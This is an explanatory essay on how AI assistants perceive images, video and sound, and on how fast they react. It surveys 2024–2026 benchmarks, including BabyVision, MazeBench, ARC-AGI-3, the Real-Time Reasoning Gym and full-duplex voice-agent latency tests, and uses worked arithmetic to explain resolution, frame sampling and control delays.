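OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish little about how their models process images, but many open models share a similar design. *BabyVLM-V2* describes a small model of this kind, which has three parts. The vision encoder, a network with about 300 million parameters, turns the picture into vectors (lists of numbers). A much smaller network, the connector, converts these into the kind of vectors the language model uses for words. The language model, with about 1.1 billion parameters, then processes the picture and the text as one sequence.

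Say the cook photographs the stove, and the picture is 4,096 pixels wide and 3,072 pixels high. Software first shrinks it to a size that the model accepts, perhaps 1,024 by 768. The encoder divides this into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which makes

(1,024 ÷ 16) × (768 ÷ 16) = 64 × 48 = 3,072 patches.

Each patch starts as 768 numbers, because each of its 256 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value. The encoder turns these numbers into a vector and mixes in information from the other patches, so the vector for an orange patch can represent a flame rather than a carrot. Many designs then merge each square of four neighbouring vectors into one to save computing power. This reduces the photograph's 3,072 vectors to 768, which the language model receives as tokens.

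Shrinking the picture does the most obvious damage, since it leaves one pixel for every sixteen in the original. If the digits on the stove's dial were 20 pixels high, they are now only 5, and a later stage can't reliably identify them. Sending the picture at full size would avoid this but take 12,288 tokens.

Losses in the encoder are harder to predict. Its vectors have room for plenty of detail, but it learns to keep whatever helps with its training task, which is often matching pictures to captions. A caption is more likely to mention a frying pan than to say which way the handle points. *From Pixels to BFS* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) recounts how researchers in 2024 collected pairs of clearly different pictures that such encoders confuse.

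Video loses more information, because the software usually passes on only some of the frames. A phone records about 30 frames a second. If the software keeps one frame a second and shrinks it to 512 by 512 pixels, each frame takes 256 tokens by the same arithmetic. Ten seconds of video then take 2,560 tokens instead of the 76,800 needed for all 300 frames at that size.

A glass that slides off a worktop 0.9 metres high hits the floor after

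*t* = √(2 × 0.9 ÷ 9.8) ≈ 0.43 seconds.

At one frame a second, there is a 57% chance that no frame shows the glass in the air. The model then has to infer the fall from a picture of a whole glass followed by a picture of broken glass. Four frames a second would always catch the fall but would use four times as many tokens. Regular motion can disappear completely. For example, at one frame a second, a spoon that circles the pan exactly once a second seems to stand still because it is in the same place in every frame.

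### Keeping knowledge out of the test

A tester who shows a model a picture of a flaming pan and asks what to put on burning oil learns little about the model's sight, because it can answer "a lid" without the picture. Widely used tests have had this weakness. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie et al., 2026) cites a finding that models could score 42.9% on MMMU, a set of 11,500 college-level questions with images, without being shown any of the images. The simplest check is to run a test without its pictures and see how much of the score remains.

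A tester can also replace the picture with an accurate written description. Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues (2025), in *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?*, built many of their spatial tasks in both forms. If a model fails with the picture but succeeds with the description, it can do the reasoning but has trouble getting information out of the picture. In an extreme case from the Stanford AI Lab, GPT-5.2 identified orientation correctly 97.9% of the time from text but only 14.3% from images, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 98.7% and 23.9%. Anthropic has made a similar swap with models that control a robot.

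However, a description such as "The pan's handle sticks out over the edge, where a child could grab it" tells the model what a person would have to notice. A fairer description would give the positions of the pan, the handle and the edge, and leave the model to work out the danger.

Changing one visual property at a time, such as size, contrast or the distance between objects, also helps show why a model fails. If a photograph is dark, cluttered and blurry, any of those could be the cause. Tests also need scores from adults, to show whether the questions have clear answers, and from children of different ages, to show how early people acquire the skill.

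### Results from 2024 to early 2026

*Vision Language Models Are Blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early study. It tested four assistants, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on seven tasks that people find trivial, such as counting how often two lines cross or saying whether two circles overlap. The models' average accuracy was below 60%. The title was an exaggeration even then, because accuracy rose to nearly 100% when the shapes were much further apart. The BLINK test, from the same year, turned 14 classic computer vision tasks into multiple-choice questions. Rodríguez Salgado reports that GPT-4V scored 51% on it and people scored 96%. Companies have replaced all these models several times since.

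*IntPhys 2* (2025), a benchmark from Meta, tests physics rather than shapes, using computer-generated videos of possible and impossible events. It covers four principles: objects continue to exist when hidden, keep their properties unless something changes them, move along continuous paths, and don't pass through each other.

The method comes from research on infants, who tend to look longer at events that surprise them. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) explains how researchers adapt it to networks that predict video. They calculate a surprise score for each frame, on the assumption that a network with a good grasp of physics will find impossible videos more surprising. In a simple version, if *ẑ*ₜ is the embedding that the network predicted for frame *t* and *z*ₜ is the actual one, the surprise is

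*S*ₜ = ‖*ẑ*ₜ − *z*ₜ‖.

The network gets a pair of videos right if its surprise is higher for the impossible one. An assistant answers in words, so a tester can ask it directly whether the event is possible.

In 2025, most of the models scored about 50% on IntPhys 2, which is what guessing would achieve, while people were nearly perfect. But the software may give a model only a sample of each video's frames. If a ball jumps from one side of the screen to the other between two sampled frames a second apart, the model may receive the same evidence as if the ball had rolled across quickly. An assistant could then fail the test of continuous motion even if it knew that balls can't teleport.

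*BabyVision*, published in January 2026, has the most useful human scores. Chen and colleagues started from textbooks for children under 12 and tests of visual development. They collected about 4,000 images and discarded those that depended on reading or cultural knowledge. Two experts had to agree on each answer. This left 388 questions of 22 types. About two-thirds of the questions require the model to supply an answer instead of choosing one from a list.

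Sixteen adults with university degrees averaged 94.1%. The best of the models, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7%, followed by GPT-5.2 at 34.4%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%. The gap varied a great deal by type of question:

| Task | Adults | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Count blocks in a 3D stack, including hidden ones | 100% | 20.5% |
| Find the identical figure | 80% | 26.5% |
| Follow a line to see what it connects | 89.5% | 31.6% |
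| Choose the view of an object from another side | 93.8% | 66.7% |
| Continue a logical pattern | 100% | 67.9% |
| All 388 questions | 94.1% | 49.7% |

In one of the line puzzles, three tangled lines lead from pieces of rubbish to coloured bins. Gemini 3 Pro switched lines where two of them crossed, so it swapped the bins for a plastic cup and an apple core. Chen and colleagues think models fail at such tasks because they turn shapes into words, and words can't capture the exact course of a curve. That is plausible, but models also did badly when they could draw the answer. On a related set of 280 questions, the best of three image generators scored 18.3%, and none of them traced a single maze correctly. The generators were different models from those that answered in words, so this isn't a clean test of the explanation, but it suggests that putting the answer into words is not the only difficulty.

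Chen and colleagues compared the models with children on only 20 questions, testing 20 children at each of four ages: 3, 6, 10 and 12. Most models did worse than the average three-year-old. Gemini 3 Pro did better, but was about 20 percentage points behind the six-year-olds, a gap of only about four questions. All the children also came from one school, so the comparison with adults on the full set of questions is much more reliable.

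*BabyVision*'s comparison of four sizes of one open model family slightly supports premise 3, the forecast that the gap will last. The smallest reasoning model, with 4 billion parameters, scored 14.6%, and the largest, with 235 billion, scored 22.2%. Making the network nearly sixty times as large therefore raised the score by less than eight points. But developers change more than size, and newer generations of models have brought much bigger gains.

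### What mazes show about seeing and reasoning

MazeBench, which Rodríguez Salgado ran in March and April 2026, is a good example of changing one property at a time. It has 110 computer-generated mazes, drawn like scenes from an old video game. A model has to give the exact shortest route from the player to the treasure, with no partial credit. Eight of the mazes are almost empty, so a model that fails them may not have found the player or the treasure. Other groups vary the size of the grid or the density of the walls, and some mazes appear both with and without traps, or in four colour schemes.

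GPT-5.5 solved 96 of the 100 mazes in the main set when it could reason for a moderate time, but only 15 without reasoning. The pictures were the same both times, so they must have contained enough information to solve most of the mazes it missed without reasoning. The models typically rewrote the picture as a grid of text and then searched for a route step by step. With reasoning, GPT-5.5 took an average of 28.6 seconds per maze, compared with 2.4 seconds without it.

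The Claude models had a different problem. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 31% from pictures but 90% when it received the correct grid as text, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 6% to 80%. Both could evidently find a route when given the positions of the walls. Opus 4.7 had improved a lot on Opus 4.6, which came out earlier the same year and solved only 4%.

Rodríguez Salgado concludes that solving the mazes this way doesn't amount to human-like spatial understanding. That may be right, but GPT-5.5 did extract usable information from the pictures, which is what perception means here. The objection is more serious for a system that has to be fast. The results table has no human scores, so it is also hard to say how far the models are from human performance. Rodríguez Salgado says that people trace even a 20 by 20 maze in seconds, but finding a path is easier than being sure it is the shortest.

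A different benchmark with the same name appeared in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra had the top score, only 14%, in a run of more than 60 hours. A run that long presumably tests planning and memory as well as sight, so the low score doesn't mean that GPT-6 Astra sees worse than GPT-5.5.

### Scores in the second half of 2026

Later tests show fast but uneven progress. Skalski (2026), in *GPT 5.6 Sol is the best "vision" model OpenAI ever released*, tested three OpenAI models for Roboflow, a company that sells computer vision tools. In object detection, which requires drawing a box around each object in a picture, GPT-5.5 scored 13.8 and its successor GPT-5.6 Sol scored 46.2, according to *GPT-5.6 Sol 视觉能力暴涨三倍*, a Chinese report on the tests (钟, 2026). Accuracy in counting objects rose from 64.9% to 73%, but accuracy in picking out one piece of text, such as the date on an invoice, fell from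 87.6% to 82.5%.

GPT-6 Astra followed in September. OpenAI reports that it scored 92.7% without tools on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding the right button or icon in detailed screenshots of professional software, up from 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its score for transcribing the sheet music of string quartets rose from 0.19 to 0.84, where 1 is a perfect copy. Sheet music consists of small marks whose exact position matters, so this result is hard to reconcile with the idea that language models can't process fine visual detail. But OpenAI may have trained the model heavily on screens and sheet music, in which case the skill may not carry over to tangled lines or stacks of blocks.

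A model has matched people on one spatial test, Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*. An agent looks at about 20 photographs of the inside of an apartment and draws a floor plan showing the rooms, their connections and their relative sizes. It does this for 50 apartments in a row and can keep notes on what it has learned. Random plans score 0 and perfect ones score 1. Gemini 4 Carbon and the human baseline both score 0.586. The agent has to recognise the same doorway from two rooms, which requires more than naming the objects in a picture. People are evidently far from perfect at this task, so matching them is a lower standard than matching adults on *BabyVision* would be.

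Scientific images remain harder. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) has 161 tasks that require a model to interpret the evidence in such images, and each model tries every task three times. In early November, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 64%. It got 103 tasks right on all three attempts, compared with 101 for GPT-6 Astra. The tasks probably also require some scientific knowledge, so a wrong answer doesn't necessarily mean that the model misperceived the image.

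*BabyVision*'s January scores predate all these gains, so they no longer show that the leading assistants see worse than small children.

### Hearing

Sound reaches a model much as pictures do, through an encoder that turns short slices of audio into vectors. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026) introduces Inkling, an open model that accepts audio directly, along with images and text. Together AI offers the smaller version, Inkling-Small, and lists its scores on two tests of speech and other sounds.

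The higher score, 90.1%, is for VoiceBench, in which people give an assistant its tasks by voice. A text-only model with a good speech-to-text program could do well on many of these tasks, so the result is weak evidence of hearing. MMAU is a better test because it also includes music and environmental sounds, which a transcript leaves out. Inkling-Small scores 77.0% on MMAU, fairly close to the score of about 82% that people got when researchers introduced the test in 2024. But the test uses finished clips, so it doesn't show whether a model would notice a smoke alarm during a conversation about something else.

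### Finding the cause of a failure

A model that misreads the stove's dial may have received too few pixels, or its encoder may have dropped the digits. The digits may also have reached the language model, which then made poor use of them. Or perhaps the question was unclear, and the model read a different dial. Each explanation predicts something different:

| Possible cause | Experiment | Result that supports it |
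|---|---|---|
| Too little resolution | Cut the dial out of the original photograph and send it at full size | The model now reads it correctly |
| Poor encoder | Train a simple classifier to read the dial from the encoder's vectors | The classifier fails even on a sharp picture |
| Poor use of what was encoded | Train the same classifier, or give the model more time to reason | The classifier or the slower model succeeds |
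| Poor reasoning | Replace the picture with an accurate description | The model still fails |
| Unclear question | Reword the question and also put it to people | Answers change with the wording, or people disagree |

The classifier in the table, called a linear probe, is kept simple so that it can only pick up information that is already easy to find in the vectors. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues used probes on open models and found that the encoders had kept enough information to solve their tasks about lines and circles, but the language models had failed to use it. Although that result is old, it shows why "the model can't see" is often too simple a diagnosis.

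Using a probe requires access to a model's inner vectors, which most outsiders who want to study GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 don't have. They can still vary the amount of reasoning, as in MazeBench. They can also test separately for lost pixels and too few tokens, two causes of error that the first row of the table combines. Cropping the dial from the original picture restores lost pixels and also gives the dial more tokens. Enlarging the dial in the shrunken picture gives it more tokens but no new detail. If enlarging it is enough to fix the answer, the shrunken picture had enough pixels, but the encoder had represented them with too few vectors.

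More pixels do not always help. In some of Roboflow's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol drew boxes far from any relevant object. According to 钟, OpenAI explained that the model becomes unstable with images of 2,000 by 2,000 pixels or more, particularly when it reasons less, and advised shrinking the images or raising the reasoning effort. If shrinking the images fixes the problem, too little detail can't be the cause. The same model failed to read the expiry date on a pack of pills. The print was small, vertical and faint, with light reflecting off it, so this one photograph can't show which of the four problems caused the failure. Testing four edited versions, each with one problem removed, would help identify the cause.

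Some tests are designed to show why a model fails. *SPINBENCH* (Zhang, Corcodel and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can work out how a scene would look from another position. It also tests the component skills separately, including recognising an object from different sides and imagining a rotation. *CubeBench* does something similar with a Rubik's Cube. Its first level gives the model the full state of the cube in symbols, so a failure there can't be due to misreading an image. Later levels give it only partial information.

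An assistant that appears not to update its memory may have failed to perceive the change. The Stanford AI Lab found that GPT-5.2 kept an outdated belief about an object's orientation in 68.9% of cases with images, even after observing the object again. The model could rarely identify orientation from an image to begin with, so in many of those cases it may not have seen that anything had changed. Giving it the new orientation in words would help to show whether the problem was in perception or memory.

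### Cropping, zooming and running code

Many harnesses let a model crop a picture, enlarge part of it or write a short program to analyse it. On the definition of perception used here, a system that zooms in on a dial and then reads it has perceived it. Critics sometimes treat using these tools as cheating, but a person who needs a magnifying glass to read the date on a pill packet still perceives the date.

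Zooming works because the harness usually keeps the original file. In the earlier example, the digits on the dial shrank from 20 pixels high to 5. If the model requests a section of the original 1,024 pixels wide, the digits are 20 pixels high again. But the model needs a reason to zoom in, so it may never look more closely at a detail that disappeared completely from the first picture.

A model that uses code to analyze an image is harder to judge. It might write a program that measures how much of the picture is bright orange, then conclude from the result that the pan is on fire. Artificial Analysis describes how models with no built-in vision interpret scientific images. It would be odd to say that such a model sees the image, but the whole system does extract information from it. As with the smoke alarm, credit depends on who did the work. The model deserves more if it wrote the program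 for this picture than if an engineer supplied a finished fire detector.

Scores with tools are therefore the ones to use for judging what an assistant can do, while judging its encoder requires scores without tools. The two kinds of scores can't be compared directly, and using tools more does not guarantee a better result. On the scientific images, Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored only one percentage point higher, 60% to 59%.

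Every extra look also takes time, and it can't recover what the harness has discarded. A model can retrieve the frames in which the glass was falling if the full recording still exists, but not if the harness kept only one frame a second from a live feed and discarded them.

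## Testing whether an assistant reacts in time

A model can interpret every picture correctly and still answer too late to be useful. Picture tests hardly measure this, because the picture stays the same however long the model reasons. To measure reactivity, a tester has to let the situation change while the model is still working.

### Two loops

Most AI agents learn, and take their tests, in a turn-based loop:

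```
while the task is not over:
    action = model(situation)              # takes as long as it takes
    situation = update(situation, action)
```

A real-time loop adds a clock:

```
while the task is not over:
    start model(situation), unless it is already running
    wait for one interval
    if the model has finished:
        action = the model's answer
    else:
        action = default
    situation = update(situation, action)
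```

*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of games built on the second loop. Each game moves on after every interval. If the model hasn't finished by then, a default action takes effect, such as standing still or continuing in the same direction. For the assistant in the kitchen, the default would be to carry on with the recipe.

If the interval is long enough for the model to finish every time, the second loop behaves just like the first. So whether a task is real-time depends on the model's speed as well as on the task.

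When the interval is too short, a model can reason well about a situation that no longer exists. Suppose the harness sends a picture of oil that has just begun to smoke. The model reasons for twenty seconds and recommends turning down the heat, which suits the picture, but by then the oil has caught fire. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider et al., 2026) calls this the stale state problem. A faster model reduces it, and so does a harness that adds new pictures while the model is reasoning. A model can also allow for its own delay by working out what the pan will look like in twenty seconds, if the near future is predictable enough.

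### What a delay costs

Balancing a pole upright shows how quickly a delay can become too long. Take a light rod one metre long, with a hinge at the bottom and a weight at the top. The further the rod tilts, the harder gravity pulls it over. For small tilts, a fall that is already under way follows

*θ*(*t*) = *θ*₀ e^(*t*/*τ*), with *τ* = √(*L*/*g*) = √(1 ÷ 9.8) ≈ 0.32 seconds.

Here *θ*₀ is the initial tilt, *L* the length of the rod and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. The time constant *τ* is the time the tilt takes to grow by a factor of e (about 2.7). In 12 milliseconds, about one step of a fast controller for a legged robot, the tilt grows by only 4%. In 2.5 seconds, about as long as GPT-5.5 took to answer a maze question without reasoning, the formula gives growth by a factor of roughly 2,500. A real rod would have fallen by then, since one tilted by one degree is lying flat after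 about 1.5 seconds.

A simple controller pushes back in proportion to the tilt and to how fast the tilt is changing. It can keep this rod upright only if its measurements are delayed by less than √2 × *τ*, or about 0.45 seconds. A more advanced controller could use an old measurement to calculate where the rod is now, but any error in the measurement grows as fast as the tilt does. An error of a tenth of a degree becomes half a degree after 0.5 seconds and 250 degrees after 2.5 seconds, which makes the prediction useless. A model with a delay of 2.5 seconds therefore can't balance the rod itself, however accurate its physics, though it might well write the program for a controller that can.

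An adult typically takes 0.2 to 0.25 seconds to press a button when a light comes on, slightly less when the signal is a sound, and longer when choosing among several buttons. A delay of 0.2 to 0.25 seconds is short enough for balancing a one-metre pole on an open hand, but too long for balancing a pencil on a fingertip. For a 19-centimetre pencil, the same calculation, adjusted for weight spread along the whole length, allows a delay of only about 0.16 seconds.

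Some animals respond much faster than that. A rat's muscles begin to tense about a hundredth of a second after a loud bang, and a goldfish can start to dart away from a threat about as quickly. But these are reflexes, and a harmless noise like a dropped pan lid can trigger them as readily as a real danger. An animal that has to judge what it is looking at needs longer. Monkeys trained to respond to certain kinds of pictures take roughly a quarter to a third of a second. An assistant that made such a judgement in half a second would be a little slower than a monkey, but would look fifty times slower if compared with a startled rat.

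### ARC-AGI-3, where time doesn't count

The ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games use the turn-based loop, so they show what an assistant can do without time pressure. The games have no instructions, so a player has to explore, work out how the objects behave, infer the goal and plan a way to reach it. About 500 members of the public took part in the human testing, and people can solve all the games.

GPT-6 Astra's score of 62.7% comes from ARC Prize's standard harness, which carries forward only the notes that the model writes. The model scored 99.9% with a second harness, which also preserves its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. The two scores come from different reasoning settings, but the model still scored 98.6% with the second harness at the setting that produced 62.7%, so nearly all of the difference is due to the harness. On games that it solved with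 both harnesses, the model was also about 3.7 times as fast with the second, presumably because it had less to work out again.

ARC Prize compared the number of actions taken on each level with the median for people who completed that level. With the second harness, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected that people would still need fewer actions than AI even after AI could finish the games.

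This is strong evidence that an assistant can learn how a small, unfamiliar world works by acting in it, which many critics had thought it couldn't do, but it is no evidence about timing. One of the games is a maze with guards and moving patrols. In another setup, which let the model run code, GPT-6 Astra wrote one program to find routes through this maze and another to predict where the patrols would go. The patrols stood still while it wrote the programs. In a real-time version, it would have had to find a safe place to stop before writing them.

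GPT-6 Astra still scored 96.7% with the second harness when its reasoning was switched off, so it might be able to play quite fast without scoring much lower. The score counts only actions, however, so it can't confirm this. ARC Prize also cautions that the real world is more complex and open-ended than its games, and this applies even to a near-perfect score.

### Adding a clock

Wen and colleagues call their collection of games the Real-Time Reasoning Gym. In Freeway, the player crosses several lanes of traffic and goes back to the start if a car hits them. In Snake, the player steers a growing snake towards food that disappears after a while, and hitting an obstacle ends the game. In Overcooked, the player makes onion soup in a kitchen shared with a scripted partner. The model receives the situation as text, including the position and speed of every car in Freeway, so errors in visual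 perception can't explain a low score.

The clock counts tokens instead of seconds. The game moves on every time the model produces 32,000 tokens under the lowest time pressure, and every 4,000 under the highest. Counting tokens makes the results repeatable on different hardware, because the time a model takes is roughly the number of tokens multiplied by the time per token.

The researchers compared two kinds of agent, using models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The planning agent ran on R1, a reasoning model, and could think through several steps of the game before producing a list of moves. The quick agent ran on V3, which answers without long reasoning, and had to choose a move at every step. Scores run from 0 to 1 and average the results from all three games, with 32 attempts per game in each condition.

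As time pressure rose from its lowest to its highest level, the planning agent's score fell from 0.92 to 0.05. Time pressure barely affected the quick agent, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became harder. One game of Snake shows both weaknesses. The quick agent went for the nearest food and was trapped three steps later. The planning agent recognized that this food was a trap, but the snake kept moving while it reasoned, and its outdated plan steered the snake into a wall.

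Wen and colleagues cut off the reasoning model, R1, at the token limit, but this did not combine its strengths with V3's. R1 scored 0.01, compared with 0.39 for V3, and usually played a sensible move only if it finished reasoning within the limit.

The paper's own design, AgileThinker, runs both models at once. The planning model reasons without interruption. Towards the end of each step, the quick model picks a move based on the latest situation and whatever the planning model has written so far. The design resembles the hybrid agents of the 1990s, which had fast and slow layers. AgileThinker's score fell only from 0.90 to 0.58 as the pressure rose, and from 0.88 to 0.50 as the games became harder. Running two models also takes more computing per step, which may account for some of its advantage.

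How much time the quick model should get depends on the game. With 8,000 tokens per step, AgileThinker did best when the quick model got about 5,000 of them in Freeway but only about 2,000 in the other two games. An engineer has to find these numbers by trial and error, and they would presumably be different in a real kitchen.

In a final experiment, the researchers replaced the token clock with a real one. DeepSeek's service took 0.047 seconds per token, so they set each step to six minutes, about as long as the service needed for 8,000 tokens:

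| Agent | Score in Freeway | Score in Snake | Score in Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick agent | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Planning agent | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| AgileThinker | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.89 |

Six minutes per move is little time pressure. Even the highest pressure in the main experiment, 4,000 tokens, corresponds to more than three minutes at DeepSeek's speed. A planning agent from 2025 that can't reliably cross a road with three minutes for every step is very far from reacting like a cat. But its reaction time could improve quickly, because the test measures time in tokens. On hardware ten times as fast, the same agent would get the same score with 19 seconds per step.

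### Training a model to keep up

The models in the Gym had never practised against a clock, so their scores don't show whether a language model could learn to keep up. Schneider and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model with 4 billion parameters, to do so. They used reinforcement learning in Snake and in Frogger, where a frog has to cross lanes of traffic. The model practised three tasks in each game, and the researchers kept a fourth for testing. In Frogger, the fourth task was to cross the road and then return to the exact starting square.

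Their intervals were much shorter than those in the Gym, from 400 tokens down to 50. A copy of the model trained only in turn-based versions of the games lost at least 97% of its reward at high pressure. Schneider and colleagues then changed the training in three ways.

First, the game keeps running while the model thinks during practice. If the model thinks for too long, a car hits the frog and the model gets no reward. It can therefore learn how much to think before each move, which it couldn't learn from a turn-based game because thinking longer has no penalty there.

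Second, they separated observing from acting. An agent normally receives a new observation only after it has acted. To address the stale state problem, the harness in the new setup inserts each new situation into the model's context as soon as it arises, even while the model is reasoning. If a car appears while the model is planning to move the frog forward, the model can change its plan.

Third, they increased the pressure gradually. Training began with 1,600 tokens per interval, and the interval became shorter every 40 training steps, for 640 steps in all. If Δ*ₙ* is the interval at training step *n* and the target is 50 tokens, the schedule is

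Δ*ₙ* = 1,600 × (50 ÷ 1,600)^(⌊*n*/40⌋ ÷ 16),

where ⌊*n*/40⌋ is the number of cuts so far. Each of the 16 cuts shortens the interval by about 20%. The model can thus first learn to play well and then learn to do it faster.

The researchers measured what each change contributed in Snake by adding them one at a time. The figures are average rewards, with 1 as the maximum, and the column headings give the tokens per interval:

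| Training | Practised tasks, 200 | 100 | 50 | New task, 200 | 100 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-based only | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| + clock running | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| + observing while reasoning | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| + gradual pressure | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

Practising against the clock made the biggest difference at every speed. New observations helped mainly at 200 tokens, perhaps because a model with only 50 has little reasoning to revise. The gradual schedule helped most on the practised tasks at high pressure. It added only 0.03 on the new task at 50 tokens, so skill at the fastest speed carried over much less well to an unfamiliar task.

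In Frogger, the versions of the model lost for different reasons. On the new task at 50 tokens, the copy with turn-based training never made a wrong move, but it lost every game because a car hit the frog while the model was still thinking. A version trained with a fixed cap on its reasoning always moved in time but lost 76% of its games through bad moves. The model with all three changes won 69% of its games, losing 19% because it was too slow and 12% through bad moves. At 400 tokens, which gave the models plenty of time, the capped version did slightly better, winning 97% of its games while the model with all three changes won 95%.

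These results count against premise 3, the forecast that no development of assistants will supply the missing capacity. With new training but the same size and design, a network that had played very badly under time pressure became fairly good. However, Schneider and colleagues tested only one small model in flat, simple games with a token clock. Their training schedule also requires someone to slow the world down at first, which is easy in a simulator but can't be done with real events such as an oil fire.

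Other researchers have shortened the wait by letting a model start reasoning before it has the whole question. In *StreamingThinker*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained small models to reason about each sentence as it arrived, and kept separate memory stores for the input and the reasoning so that the models could read and reason at the same time. With text arriving at the speed of ordinary speech, the final answer came more than 60% sooner, with about the same accuracy. If a cook described a problem in five sentences, such a model could start reasoning after the first instead of waiting for the fifth.

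### Voice assistants that listen while they speak

Speech is a good test of reactivity because people notice delays of well under a second. Older voice assistants use one program to turn speech into text, a language model to write a reply, and a third program to read it aloud. None of these steps can begin until a small program called a turn detector signals that the user has finished. In *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, Uberti and Malkani (2026) describe the dilemma this created at OpenAI. If the detector signals too early, the assistant cuts the user off, and if it signals too late, the assistant seems slow.

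A similar choice arises when the user interrupts. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (2026) compares two popular toolkits for building such chains. By default, an assistant built with Pipecat stops talking after 0.2 seconds of speech from the user, while one built with LiveKit stops after 0.5 seconds. A longer wait makes a cough less likely to silence the assistant, but it also delays the response to a shout of "Stop!"

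Newer systems are full-duplex, meaning that they listen and speak at the same time. *Interaction Models* describes one design, which Thinking Machines presented in May 2026. The model takes in 0.2 seconds of sound and video, produces 0.2 seconds of output, and repeats. This is the real-time loop with a very short interval. The design needs no turn detector, because the model itself determines in each interval whether to output speech or silence.

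A model that has to respond every 0.2 seconds has no time for long reasoning, so it passes hard questions to a second model in the background. OpenAI's full-duplex model, GPT-Live, came out in July 2026 and at first passed such questions to GPT-5.5. Developers can now pair it with GPT-6 Astra. AgileThinker divides the work in much the same way. Uberti and Malkani acknowledge that the voice model can keep a conversation going for a short while but can't hide a very slow answer. A quick "let me check" is therefore a poor guide to how soon the user gets useful advice.

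### How quickly they reply

Roy, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *IndicFDB*, ran one of the largest comparisons, with 12,350 recordings in ten languages spoken in India. They measured the average delay before each system replied. They also checked whether it stayed quiet when a speaker paused for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds in the middle of a turn. Each range in the table covers the languages that the researchers tested for that system:

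| System | Delay after the user finishes | Delay after an interruption | Pauses it waited through |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Live | 0.07–0.28 s | 0.14–0.32 s | 24–74% |
| PersonaPlex (English only) | 0.36 s | 0.31 s | 90% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 1.13–1.40 s | 1.10–1.29 s | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 1.75–2.20 s | 1.49–1.73 s | 99.7–100% |
| Grok Voice | 2.46–2.56 s | 1.63–1.95 s | 99–99.7% |

People in the same recordings took 0.25 to 0.32 seconds on average to reply, so GPT-Live was faster in nine of the ten languages. But for the human average, Roy and colleagues kept only exchanges in which the reply began within half a second and nobody talked over anyone else.

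In ordinary conversation, people are often faster still. *InteractionBench* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that a new speaker typically starts 0.15 seconds before the previous one has finished. People can start before there is any silence to react to because they predict how the sentence will end, just as a good pole-balancing program predicts where the rod will be.

GPT-Live replied quickly, but it often mistook a pause for the end of a turn and began talking, in up to three-quarters of cases for Bengali. The slower commercial systems almost never did this. Across all languages, every system that replied in less than a second failed to wait through at least a tenth of the pauses, and every system that waited through more than 99% of them took at least 1.1 seconds to reply. A system could presumably avoid this trade-off by getting better at predicting when a speaker has finished,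 which depends on understanding the sentence as well as on speed.

GPT-Live's figures also need confirmation. He and colleagues found that its audio stream leaves out silent stretches, which makes replies seem earlier than they were unless the tester rebuilds the timeline before measuring delays. In their tests, sound reached the user about 1.5 seconds later than the time on GPT-Live's server. GPT-Live passed 86% of their timing tests when replies were timed as the user would hear them, but only 56% after they removed this delay. Presumably the delay had hidden some replies that began too early, so a timing score describes the model and the connection together.

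Other tests in 2026 gave mixed results. Thinking Machines reports an average delay of 0.40 seconds for its own model, against 0.57 to 2.14 seconds for competing models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) reports that GPT-Live scored 30 percentage points higher than the older GPT-Realtime-2.1 on a test of pauses, turns and interruptions. But in *SPEARBench* (2026), most full-duplex models replied more slowly than models that take turns. And *HiThink Turn* (2026) describes a chain of separate programs that, with a better turn detector, replies in 0.625 seconds, about half the time that Gemini 3.8 Live needs. The criticism that language models are too slow for conversation is now wrong, and the full-duplex design is only one of the reasons.

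### Stopping and speaking up

An assistant that is giving dangerous advice should stop as soon as the cook shouts. *DuplexAct* (Dong, Tan et al., 2026) measured how long voice models kept talking after a user interrupted them. The open model Moshi took 0.96 seconds, GPT-Realtime-2.1 took 1.61, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live took 1.74. All four commercial models stopped every time. Their delays are several times as long as a human reaction to a sound, but most cooks could tolerate them.

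The friend who shouts "fire" does something harder, because the friend has to interrupt without being asked. Dong and colleagues tested this too, and some of their cases were warnings about safety at home or in a car. They recorded whether a model spoke up while the user was still talking, and then whether what it said was appropriate. Moshi spoke up in 67.5% of cases but never said anything appropriate. GPT-Realtime-2.1 spoke up in 8.8% of cases, and 8.6% of those interruptions were appropriate, so it succeeded in less than 1% of all cases. Freeze-Omni did best of the ten models tested, interrupting appropriately in about 5% of cases. The test did not include GPT-Live.

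This is the worst result for assistants in any of these voice tests, and the critics can fairly cite it. But it may reflect training more than ability. Users dislike assistants that interrupt, so developers have good reason to train models to keep quiet. The same commercial models correctly stayed silent in 89% to 99.8% of cases where the user was still speaking and wanted no reply. Before concluding that a model can't interrupt in an emergency, someone would have to train it to recognise emergencies and reward it for interrupting.

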